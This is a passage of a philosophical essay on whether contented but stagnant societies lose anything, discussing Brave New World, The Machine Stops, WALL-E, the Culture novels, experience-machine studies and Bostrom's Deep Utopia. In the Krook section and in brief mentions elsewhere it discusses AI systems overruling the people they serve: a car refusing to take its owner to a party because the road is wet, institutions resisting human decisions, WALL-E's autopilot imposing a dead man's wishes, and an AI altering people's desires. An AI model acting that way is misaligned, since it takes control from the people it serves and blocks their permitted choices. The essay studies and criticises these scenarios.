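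Agreement among many stories does little to make them more trustworthy as arguments. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. One pair is gratification and alienation: people hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that they will then no longer need one another. Vashti, who would rather see her son on a screen than visit him, fits this pair well. Another pair is the hope for a life without work and the fear of becoming obsolete. Neither fear is quite the same as the fear of comfortable stagnation. Lonely people may keep developing, for example, while people in a close-knit village may not.

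Cave and Dihal's survey of 300 works is good evidence of what people worry about. But authors read and parody each other, as Huxley did with Wells, so the works are not independent forecasts. Cave and Dihal warn that these hopes and fears may have little to do with the real technology but may still affect how people build and regulate it.

Stories can also contribute ideas to an argument. The computer engineer Wei Dai distinguishes fictional evidence from fictional insight, which *Learning from counterfactuals* describes as finding in fiction an idea one had not considered before. Stuart Russell uses *The Machine Stops* this way. He takes from Forster's story the question of whether people would go on learning once machines held their knowledge, but he bases his answer on how much teaching civilisation has needed so far.

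A story can also show that something is possible, at least in the sense that its events are consistent with one another. In "The Machine Stops", Vashti's ancestors lose their independence without being conquered, which is enough to challenge the claim that a people can lose its independence only by conquest. But the story doesn't show how likely such a loss is, and an author can include something impossible without readers noticing. In Forster's story, for instance, silence kills people, and it is doubtful that it could.

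Stories may also show people what they value. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Art and Moral Knowledge*, Baccarini (2010) draws on the philosopher Noël Carroll to defend this idea against three objections. These are that the lessons of art are banal, since nobody needs *Crime and Punishment* to learn that murder is wrong, that artworks offer no evidence, and that they offer no arguments. Baccarini replies that a person can hold several beliefs without connecting them. A meat-eater may think it wrong to hurt harmless animals, and know where meat comes from, but draw no conclusion until she visits a slaughterhouse. A novel or a film can have the same effect. *The Machine Stops* might lead a reader who already believes that a visit is better than a video call to connect that belief with the fact that she visits her mother less every year.

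But skilful art can also corrupt people's judgement. Baccarini's example is *Triumph of the Will*, the Nazi propaganda film. He wants people to check what an artwork makes them feel against their other beliefs and experience, and to revise their views gradually. For *Brave New World*, a good first step is to identify which parts of the book cause readers' feelings about it.

### Changing Brave New World one feature at a time

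We can apply Dennett's test to *Brave New World* by changing one feature of the story at a time and seeing whether we still judge the World State bad even though its citizens are content.

Suppose first that *Brave New World* had no castes. Every embryo gets enough oxygen, and the labour-saving machines in Mond's Inventions Office do the Epsilons' work. Mond would predict a civil war, like the one on Cyprus, but the test is only whether such a society would be good if it lasted. No technician has made anyone stupid, so Bostrom's complaint about crippled capacities no longer applies, and neither does much of Adorno's about domination. But the nurses still give babies electric shocks, which would horrify most parents and anyone who thinks children should be able to form their own opinions.

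The next change removes the shocks and the sleep-teaching. Citizens now take soma and go to the feelies because they have tried them and like them, so nobody can complain that the State has manufactured their wants. The people who still object are those who share the Savage's low opinion of these pleasures and those who hate censorship, since Mond still keeps the old books in his safe.

If the citizens of *Brave New World* had good films and concerts instead of the feelies, and could weep at *Othello*, many readers who share the Savage's taste would be satisfied. Their objection was mainly to bad taste, which is also common in free countries. Readers who think people should make art as well as enjoy it could still object if the citizens left all the writing to machines.

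Then Mond opens the safe and publishes everything he knows, including his opinion that there is quite probably a God. Some citizens may change their lives. Those who don't are now much closer to having informed preferences, so an outsider can no longer assume that they are content only because they are ignorant. A political objection remains, because the Controllers still decide everything and could lock the safe again at any time. Sparrow would object to that however kindly they governed.

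Finally, anyone may leave. For this to be a real option, there must be boats, an island with doctors, and a way back for people who regret going. Citizens can also dismiss the Controllers, who therefore no longer rule as guardians. This leaves a prosperous country whose well-informed people have stopped developing and are happy about it. Zarathustra would still despise them, but someone who cares only that people choose freely has little left to object to, except perhaps that children will grow up seeing few examples of any other life.

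By this point most of the horror has gone, though some readers will still think the situation is a pity. That milder feeling is the novel's only support for the value claim, because the horror came from things that are not part of the claim.

The test has its own weaknesses. The order of the changes matters, because a right to leave would do little for a Delta who still screamed at the sight of a flower. By the last step, readers are also judging a society that Huxley never described, so they have to imagine its people and can make them as lively or as dull as suits their opinion.

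### What the authors add to satisfaction

All four stories make contented people look worse than contentment alone would. All but Nietzsche's include compulsion, but killing strong babies, as in *The Machine Stops*, or locking up the captain, as in *WALL-E*, would be wrong in a miserable society too.

All of these stories also use ugliness to put the audience off their characters. Forster gives Vashti a face "as white as a fungus", Nietzsche's last human beings hop about and blink, and Stanton's passengers can't stand up. Wells's pretty Eloi are easier to like, and his Time Traveller grows fond of one of them, Weena.

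Huxley relies most on satire. His citizens comfort one another with lines such as "a gramme is better than a damn", which makes contentment sound stupid, though plenty of contented people in real life are witty. Readers enjoy laughing at the citizens, and in doing so they accept that the citizens are ridiculous without hearing an argument for it.

The dissenters want things that an educated reader already admires. Kuno wants to see the stars, the Savage wants Shakespeare, and the captain wants to go home and grow things. None of them wants to leave so that he can go back to persecuting his neighbours, although some people in any large population would. Readers side with the hero because he shares their views, and they can easily treat that agreement as a discovery. *Brave New World* might leave a different impression if it were told by Lenina Crowne, the cheerful young woman the Savage falls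 in love with. She likes him, but when she offers to sleep with him, he calls her a strumpet and hits her.

### The experience machine

Several philosophers have varied the details of a much simpler story about satisfaction and counted how people respond. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could give a person any experience she wanted. She would feel as if she were writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. In his 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, everyone may use them, and a person who plugs in does so for life and forgets having done it.

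Nozick thought most people would refuse to enter the experience machine, and would be right to, because they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. For decades philosophers treated this as a refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) lists 28 scholars who had said so, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

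Most people do refuse Nozick's machine. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned duties to their families, which Nozick had asked them to ignore. When Guido Löhr tested philosophers in 2018, 46 per cent of those who chose reality had misimagined the story in some such way, compared with 39 per cent of the other people who chose it.

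De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people were just attached to the life they had, and reversed the question. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. In one version your real life is in a maximum-security prison, and in another you are a millionaire in Monaco.

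This reversal makes the machine the familiar option, so attachment to the familiar now favours the machine. Weijers tried to remove the problem with a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without knowing it. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Participants had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and friends. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) kept Boris but made the two lives equally enjoyable. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a short version of Nozick's story with one in which a pill produces the pleasure.

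| Study | The choice | Preferred reality, or refused the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Whether to enter Nozick's 1974 machine | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to enter the machine, in a short version | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Whether to take a pleasure pill | 47% |
| De Brigard | Whether to leave the machine for a prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Whether to leave the machine for a rich life in Monaco | 50% |
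| Weijers | Which life is best for Boris, if the machine is far more enjoyable | about 45% |
| Rowland | Which life is best for Boris, if both are equally enjoyable | 90% |

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes people's reluctance to plug in partly to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are, and partly to risk aversion. Status quo bias probably explains some of the difference between 84 and 50 per cent. But it can't explain the difference between De Brigard's two versions, because both begin in the machine. Rowland's explanation is that people value both pleasure and reality, but pleasure more. Someone with these values would stay in the machine to avoid prison, and would choose reality for Boris if Boris lost nothing by it.

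The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Rowland's study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. The Encyclopedia's other objection is stronger. When the lives are equally pleasant, anyone who isn't completely certain that pleasure is all that matters has a reason to choose reality, in case something else matters too. So the 90 per cent who chose reality may not care much about it.

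The pill is closer to *Brave New World* than the machine is. It changes how people feel without changing what they see, much as soma does in small doses, and about half the participants said they would take it. This suggests that some of readers' disgust at soma comes from the society around it. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing the pill with the machine, since the pill doesn't cut anyone off from reality. The samples are also narrow, because De Brigard and Weijers questioned students at English-speaking universities. Participants were also guessing about a choice that nobody has ever faced.

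The experiments have a larger limitation for comfortable stagnation, because they measure how much people care about contact with reality and provide little evidence of how much they care about development. Nozick's machine can give people difficult goals, and in both stories Boris faces tough situations and feels grief inside it. He might even learn real mathematics there. Vashti, by contrast, lives in the real world but has stopped developing. To test the value claim, researchers would need to offer two real lives, equally pleasant and equally useful to others, with the person continuing to develop in only one.

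### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's article about enhancing human intelligence, proposes a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that raising people's intelligence would make things worse should ask whether lowering it would make things better. If she thinks that would be worse too, she has to explain why people have exactly the right amount now. If she can't, she is probably just attached to the amount she is used to.

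The same test applies to the effort people must make to get what they want. Many viewers of *WALL-E* think that needing less effort would be bad for us, but hardly any of them want to go back to carrying water from a well. They therefore need a reason to think that life in the 2020s demands about the right amount of effort. One possible reason is that relief from drudgery helps people develop up to a point, by giving them time, and after that hinders them, by taking away their reasons to try. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the turning point falls in our own decade. Nietzsche was already worried in 1883, when most European families had no running hot water.

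Bostrom and Ord have a second test for people who can offer an explanation. A version about comfort might start with an illness that spreads around the world and makes every task more tiring, so an AI takes over just enough chores to make up for it. Twenty years later the illness disappears. Should people take the chores back? Someone who says no, because they are making good use of the rest, has a reason to accept the same help now, without the illness, while someone who says yes seems to value the effort itself.

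The result is different when the test is applied to development. Someone who thinks it would be bad if people stopped learning and creating can also say it would be good if they did more of both. She isn't defending the present amount, so the test gives no reason to suspect her of status quo bias. Her claim that learning and creating are valuable therefore passes, even if the common feeling that life has recently become too easy does not.

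Contented people can also be biased towards the status quo. The captain of the Axiom is at first relieved to stay in space, and a passenger who had spent forty years in a hover chair would probably vote to stay in it. That vote would be weak evidence that life in the chair was better, since half of De Brigard's participants said they would rather stay in a machine than be rich in Monaco.

### Banks's Culture

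Some stories about satisfied people have the opposite effect on readers. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set a series of novels, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), in the Culture, a civilisation where superintelligent AIs called Minds run the spaceships and most of the artificial worlds. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels* (2017) recommends the worldview behind the Culture as a source of inspiration.

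In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes a fictional society of thirty trillion citizens, who usually live for three and a half to four centuries. Machines do all the necessary work, and human labour is more like a hobby. There are no laws, only manners, though a drone follows a murderer for life to make sure he doesn't kill again. Citizens can release drugs into their own blood by thinking about it, without side effects or addiction. The starships don't need humans, whose status aboard is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

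The Culture resembles *Brave New World* after all five changes. It has no castes, information is free, nothing is compulsory and anyone may leave, but they then lose access to its technology. Citizens vote on any issue one of them raises, and the machines usually carry out the decision. Banks writes that if everybody chose to spend most of their time drugged, people would know that something was wrong with their reality and would, one hopes, improve it. Mond, by contrast, treats the same wish for escape as a reason to hand out more soma.

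Many readers like the society in the Culture novels. Even *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, an essay criticizing the Culture because almost everyone there accepts death, says its author would "Absolutely" live there. These readers are enthusiasts and may not be typical. Still, their reaction shows that readers don't always recoil from a society in which machines look after satisfied people. Readers' reactions depend a great deal on what else the author puts in.

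The Culture, however, is not a clear case of comfortable stagnation. Individuals keep developing because their education goes on until death, but the society has hardly changed for thousands of years. Banks allows that we might find this stability either very peaceful or "ultimately rather disappointing", depending on our temperament. He also thinks its people would find mere enjoyment slightly empty. They need the Contact section to feel useful at second hand, because it meddles in less fortunate civilisations to improve them.

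In the summer of 2026, The Free Press reported that Musk had told The Economist that his ideas about the impact of AI came straight from Banks. Earlier, in remarks that Language Log's *The future of AI* transcribed, he had called the Culture books probably the best vision of a future AI. The books do describe a future he would like, but Banks's own essay begins by saying that the Culture "doesn't really exist". The Minds are kind because Banks made them kind, so the novels can't show that a real superintelligence would be kind, or explain how to build one that was. Generalising from fictional evidence in the hopeful direction is no safer than arguing from *The Terminator*.

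In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues instead that the humans of the Culture are no longer the main characters of their own story. If they want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it rather than telling them to work out how to get it themselves. Their games are very complicated but have no lasting consequences, and they don't seem to get any wiser in four hundred years. Their good works don't make them main characters either, since the Minds could do those better and faster. He compares them with the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who fight a war that the lion Aslan could have won without them.

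He then changes one feature, much as Dennett recommends, and asks whether people would prefer to have the same wealth, health and freedom without any Minds around. Yudkowsky thinks that many would, and he is probably right about people who want to matter. One reader replied that the humans need the Minds to protect them from the sort of conqueror who has ruined so many civilisations before. The Minds may also make the wealth possible, in which case nobody can have the rest of the Culture without them. Someone who has never expected to affect the course of history may not feel that a Mind has taken anything from her.

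*Amputation of Destiny* suggests two solutions. Either superintelligences should stay out of the way while people make their own future, or human-level minds should have "a different emotional makeup", so that they don't mind being overshadowed. The first would suit Yudkowsky's own view that people should grow more capable over time. The second would create people who are easier to satisfy, which is how Mond's technicians solve the same problem.

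## Whether anything is lost if nobody minds

The technicians in *Brave New World* make people who are content with what they get, and an AI could presumably do the same more thoroughly. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong in such a society, when nobody living there thinks so, needs an argument for that view.

1. In these worlds everyone's preferences are satisfied.
2. These worlds are much worse than others within reach.
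3. So satisfying preferences is not all that matters.

The conclusion follows, because if satisfying preferences were all that mattered, a world that satisfied every preference could hardly be much worse than another world with the same people. But "preferences" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Someone who thinks only informed preferences count can agree that Vashti has what she wants now and that her life is a poor one, because he never thought present preferences were all that mattered. The argument challenges him only if its first premise is also true of informed preferences.

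### People who do mind

In these stories some people do mind. Forster's Kuno, Huxley's Helmholtz and the captain in *WALL-E* all come to want something that their world doesn't offer. But the discontent of a few people can't explain why a world of millions is much worse than another. If we add up satisfied preferences, Kuno's misery counts for very little against the contentment of everyone who thinks he is mad. Readers who dislike his world don't dislike it only because he is unhappy there.

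Earlier generations are more numerous. The builders of Forster's Machine left full directions, presumably so that their successors would understand it. The Axiom's first passengers in *WALL-E* booked a five-year cruise, and the eight hundred people the authorities shot in *Brave New World* wanted a simpler life. If the wishes of the dead count, these worlds frustrate many preferences, and someone who thinks only preferences matter can condemn these worlds without giving up that theory.

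Most of us give some weight to the wishes of the dead, and would feel uneasy about breaking a promise to a dying mother. But our great-grandparents may also have wanted us to keep their religion and marry within the village, and few people think they have to. In WALL-E, the ship's autopilot, AUTO, carries out one dead man's wishes for nearly seven centuries, and the living suffer for it.

Suppose that Kuno was never born, that the builders of the Machine wanted exactly this life for their descendants, and that everyone underground would still choose it if they knew what they were missing. The first premise would then be true in every sense. But none of the four works describes such a world, and it has none of the characters who made the second premise seem obvious.

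### The complaint problem

The complaint problem is the difficulty of saying who is worse off in a society where nobody has a complaint and nobody would have one however much they learned. People can be worse off without minding. Suppose a father secretly gambles away the money that his daughter's grandmother left for her education. The daughter has no complaint, but she would have one if she found out, so her informed preferences explain what she has lost. That explanation isn't available in a society without any dissidents, even potential ones.

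If well-being consists in getting what one wants, nobody there is worse off, and the second premise is false. Hedonism seems to give the same answer, since for a hedonist knowledge, friendship and achievement matter only as far as they are pleasant or lead to pleasure. Hedonists can also explain why the rest of us resist this, by saying that friendship and achievement usually bring pleasure, so we learn to value them for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* replies that one could equally argue that we overrate pleasure because it generally helps people to achieve things.

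Hedonists would defend comfort less reliably than Mond might hope. If people could have far more pleasure than Nietzsche's last human beings get from warm beds and good digestion, a hedonist will agree that the last human beings' world is much worse than others within reach. He accepts the whole argument, including its conclusion, but for reasons unrelated to development, and his remedy might be a better kind of soma.

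A world might also be worse without being worse for anybody. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that, even if nobody ever saw either, a beautiful world would be better than one that was "simply one heap of filth". If he was right, the end of painting and mathematics might make the world worse without harming anyone. Many people disagree with him, and even those who agree might hesitate to disturb a contented population for the sake of a value that benefits nobody.

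### Four ways to find a loss

The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill, a hedonist, wanted to answer the charge that hedonism was a "doctrine worthy only of swine". He proposed that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by most people who have experienced both. By this test, a contented man's lack of complaint doesn't settle which life is better, because he has known only one of them.

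The usual criticism of Mill's idea of quality is that if the judges prefer poetry because it is more enjoyable, quality is only quantity again, and if they prefer it although it is less enjoyable, something other than pleasure matters. Someone defending the value claim can accept the second result. The choice of judges is a more serious problem. A woman who has spent twenty years on mathematics can't learn what a life without curiosity is like by taking a month off, because she would still be curious. The people who know that life from experience have lost their curiosity, and many of them are content. If we disqualify them on the ground that they can no longer judge, we guarantee a verdict in favour of striving by excluding everyone who would have disagreed.

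Another possible loss is autonomy, since running one's own life may be good for a person even if she doesn't care about it. That would explain what the passengers in *WALL-E* lack, and it fits Sparrow's objection to kind masters. But people who run their own lives can decide to stop developing, as the Epicurean did, and he is as autonomous as anyone. Autonomy is therefore a reason to object to arrangements in which someone else is in charge, but not to stagnation itself.

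Philosophers who think that achievement and knowledge are good in themselves, often because they would refuse Nozick's experience machine, can say that Vashti lacks them whether or not she misses them. This view addresses stagnation directly, but it also implies that a man who has given the great symphonies a fair hearing and found them dull has a poorer life for staying at home. Some things may be good for people who would never care about them, but it is hard to say how, and harder to say how good. A society can also stop growing without losing what it already knows. Nietzsche's last human being, for example, "knows everything that has happened".

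Finally, we can compare people with what they might have become. This works well for Huxley's oxygen-starved Epsilon, who would otherwise have had a better mind. It works less well for some other harms in the same hatchery. Most of the identical embryos would never have existed if the technicians had left the egg alone, so being made in a batch didn't leave them worse off.

Everybody also leaves most of their abilities undeveloped. A good vet might have made a good pianist, and nobody pities her. We would pity her if her parents had locked the piano, or if she had never heard one, so we seem to mind the missing opportunity more than the undeveloped talent. *When Autonomy Breaks* quotes Mill's comparison of human nature to a tree, "which requires to grow and develop itself on all sides". Mill meant growth driven by the tree's own inward forces, so the comparison counts heavily against Huxley's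 planners, who stunt people's development, and much less against someone who had every chance to grow and felt no urge to.

### A happy slave

In 1857 George Fitzhugh, an American defender of slavery, called the slaves of the South the happiest people in the world. A year later the politician James Henry Hammond described them as "happy, content, unaspiring", counting their lack of aspiration in slavery's favour. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had written in 1845 that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. *When Autonomy Breaks* retells this history and concludes that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy.

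If that is right, slavery was never a case in which nobody minded, so it can't show what would be wrong with such a case. It does show that reports of contentment deserve little trust when they come from people who benefit from the arrangement, as Mond does.

Philosophers who discuss the happy slave usually imagine someone who is truly content, has a kind owner, and would stay content if he knew everything about freedom. Most people still object, which suggests that a situation can be unacceptable even if nobody minds it. But they object to one person owning another, which has little to do with whether the slave is developing. The Stoic Epictetus studied philosophy while he was a slave in Rome, and his enslavement was wrong even though his mind was growing. The happy slave example therefore supports the view that satisfying preferences is not all that matters, but it doesn't show that stagnation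 is bad.

### An informed choice

Suppose everyone on an island of ten thousand people has spent some years striving and some years at ease. After a decade of debate, they vote unanimously to give up research, new art and difficult ambitions. They can reverse the decision whenever they like.

The islanders have tried both achievement and comfort, as Mill required of competent judges, and they prefer comfort. They govern themselves, and nobody has kept them from developing. A critic who values achievement can still tell them that they are making a mistake, and they can answer that they have tried achievement and know what it is like.

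Their children never voted. To choose with the same knowledge, they would need years of striving too, so the island has to keep teaching difficult things to every generation. If it stops, the grandchildren will know no more about the alternatives than Vashti does. A society can therefore keep making an informed choice to stagnate in comfort only if its young people are still developing, which means the stagnation is incomplete.

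### Great art, close friends and no growth

Suppose instead that people play Beethoven's quartets superbly and keep their friends for life, but nobody composes anything new or surpasses their grandparents at anything. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers a condition in which no further growth is possible and says it need not be tedious. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he compares it to "a living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing while the rules that produce them stay the same.

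Bostrom also tells his imaginary students that no lecture of his will interest them as much as a toy xylophone did at age one. In percentage terms, a baby progresses faster than an adult ever will, but adults understand far more, and hardly anyone would trade places with the baby to progress faster. The level a person or society has reached matters too, and a society can stop growing at a high level.

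Few people would call the quartet players' society a dystopia, and many would prefer it to their own. It is hard to argue that it is much worse than other achievable societies. Readers who recoil from *Brave New World* may therefore be reacting more to the lack of art and friendship than to the lack of growth. People who value growth for its own sake will think the quartet players have lost something, but they would find it hard to call the loss large.

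### Deep Utopia

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is mainly about what would still be worth doing if superintelligence had solved every practical problem. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work, and deep redundancy, in which there is no practical reason to do anything. Exercise becomes unnecessary if tiny robots can condition our bodies while we sleep, and so does study if an AI can edit knowledge into our brains.

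In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. He asks whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs". He answers by adding one kind of value at a time, starting with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily. He then adds richer experiences, such as understanding a truth or contemplating something beautiful.

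Activities come next, and people would need goals for them. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she has set herself the goal of getting it there with a club. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose. Other people can also give someone a purpose that nobody had to invent. If your friend wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you, and The Independent gives the example of a gift made by hand. Lastly, Bostrom expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors, which more urgent needs now hide.

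This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that there would be nothing left to do, but people might not choose to do what remains. Golf works only for players who refuse the shortcut, and research on effort suggests that people often take the easy option even when they would have been glad they chose the harder one. The purposes that come from other people are also less secure than they seem. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, mentions a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him, though some of her friends would already rather talk to an AI. Bostrom grants that better artificial companions would remove one way people are useful to each other.

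Astral Codex Ten's reviewer doubts that even sport would survive. If a computer could work out from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift next year, there would be little reason to hold the contest. The reviewer prefers an idea Bostrom mentions only in passing: zones without any utopian technology, where a climber who fell on Everest could die. That raises the awkward question of what to do if she is lying in a crevasse, shouting that she has changed her mind.

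Hammerton's main criticism is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh rich experience against lost meaning. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which redundant people could no longer do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good shouldn't be enough, and suggests that rich experience might make up for any meaning people lost. The second premise has the same gap, since "much worse" depends on how gains and losses are weighed. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the book does not argue for a thesis, so it would be unfair to expect a verdict from it. It does give a fuller picture of the alternatives, and the better life with superintelligence could be, the worse mere comfort looks by comparison.

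### When Autonomy Breaks

Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp takes a much darker view in *When Autonomy Breaks*, which treats contented surrender to AI as an existential risk. He assumes an AI that acts in people's best interests. Once it makes better decisions than they do, those who insist on deciding for themselves get worse results, so people let it choose their jobs, partners and votes. Institutions then begin to resist human decisions because the AI's are faster and better. In one of his examples, a car refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the road is wet.

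Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to manage someone's affairs. The singer Britney Spears spent thirteen years in one, under her father, and told a judge in 2021, "I just want my life back." Her objection makes her case a vivid example of losing control, but it also means the case can't show that the arrangement would have been as bad if she had been happy with it.

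Krook assumes that even for people who are happy to lose their autonomy, the loss is a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". This is very close to assuming the conclusion, that something of value is lost even if nobody minds. He supports it with the example of the happy slave, but he doesn't believe the slave is really happy. The assumption also looks too strong. Krook cites a study of insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars led to 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers. Someone who gives up driving for that reason has made a sensible trade. He may mean that no reward could compensate for losing all control over one's life, which is much more plausible. But people in his account lose that control gradually, through a series of sensible trades, and he concedes that it is unclear where to draw the line.

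Krook's assumptions also conflict. If nothing can make up for the loss of autonomy, an AI that took it away would not be acting in people's best interests, however well it managed their money. An AI that did act in their interests would hand some decisions back, as Russell's parent eventually stops tying the child's shoelaces. Krook can answer that people might insist on giving up their autonomy anyway, but then the AI would have to overrule them to protect their autonomy.

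His argument is stronger on how hard it would be to recover. If a performer who could still run a world tour needed thirteen years to get out of an arrangement she hated, people who had forgotten how to make decisions, and didn't mind, might never try.

### A pity or a catastrophe

Even if every reply to the complaint problem worked, the replies would show only that comfortable stagnation forgoes something better, which is far from showing that it is a catastrophe. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The quartet players don't live in such a civilisation, and neither do the islanders, who have health, friends and peace.

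An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, defines dystopia more broadly as "a civilization devoid of most value". The entry points out that a classical utilitarian might apply the term to a world where everyone permanently had the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because far more happiness was possible. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would presumably welcome the same world.

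How much a comfortable, stagnant society loses depends on how good life could have become. Suppose an average life today is worth 5, a life of comfortable stagnation 6, and the best achievable life 8. Stopping at 6 would be a pity, but still an improvement on the present. If the best achievable life is worth 600, a society that stops at 6 forever loses 99 per cent of what it could have had, even though its people live exactly the same lives in both cases. Nobody knows whether the right figure is nearer to 8 or to 600, and the four works don't help answer this because they hardly describe any better society.

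*Existential risk is badly named*, another EA Forum post, recommends discussing extinction separately from stagnation. Most moral theories agree that it would be terrible if everyone died, so the case against extinction doesn't depend on one contested idea of a desirable future. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the concept of existential risk always involves a value judgement, and that this matters especially with AI. He thought it would be a bit of a letdown if people did "the same old human things" for millions of years.

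Whether a loss is permanent matters as well as its size. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. The two can differ for a contented society. If the islanders could vote again but almost certainly never will, they have kept their potential but lost much of the expected value. If they do vote again and change their minds, they have lost only the years in between. But if an AI has altered them so that none of them could want anything else, their first vote is permanent, and none of them will ever be able to tell whether it was a mistake.
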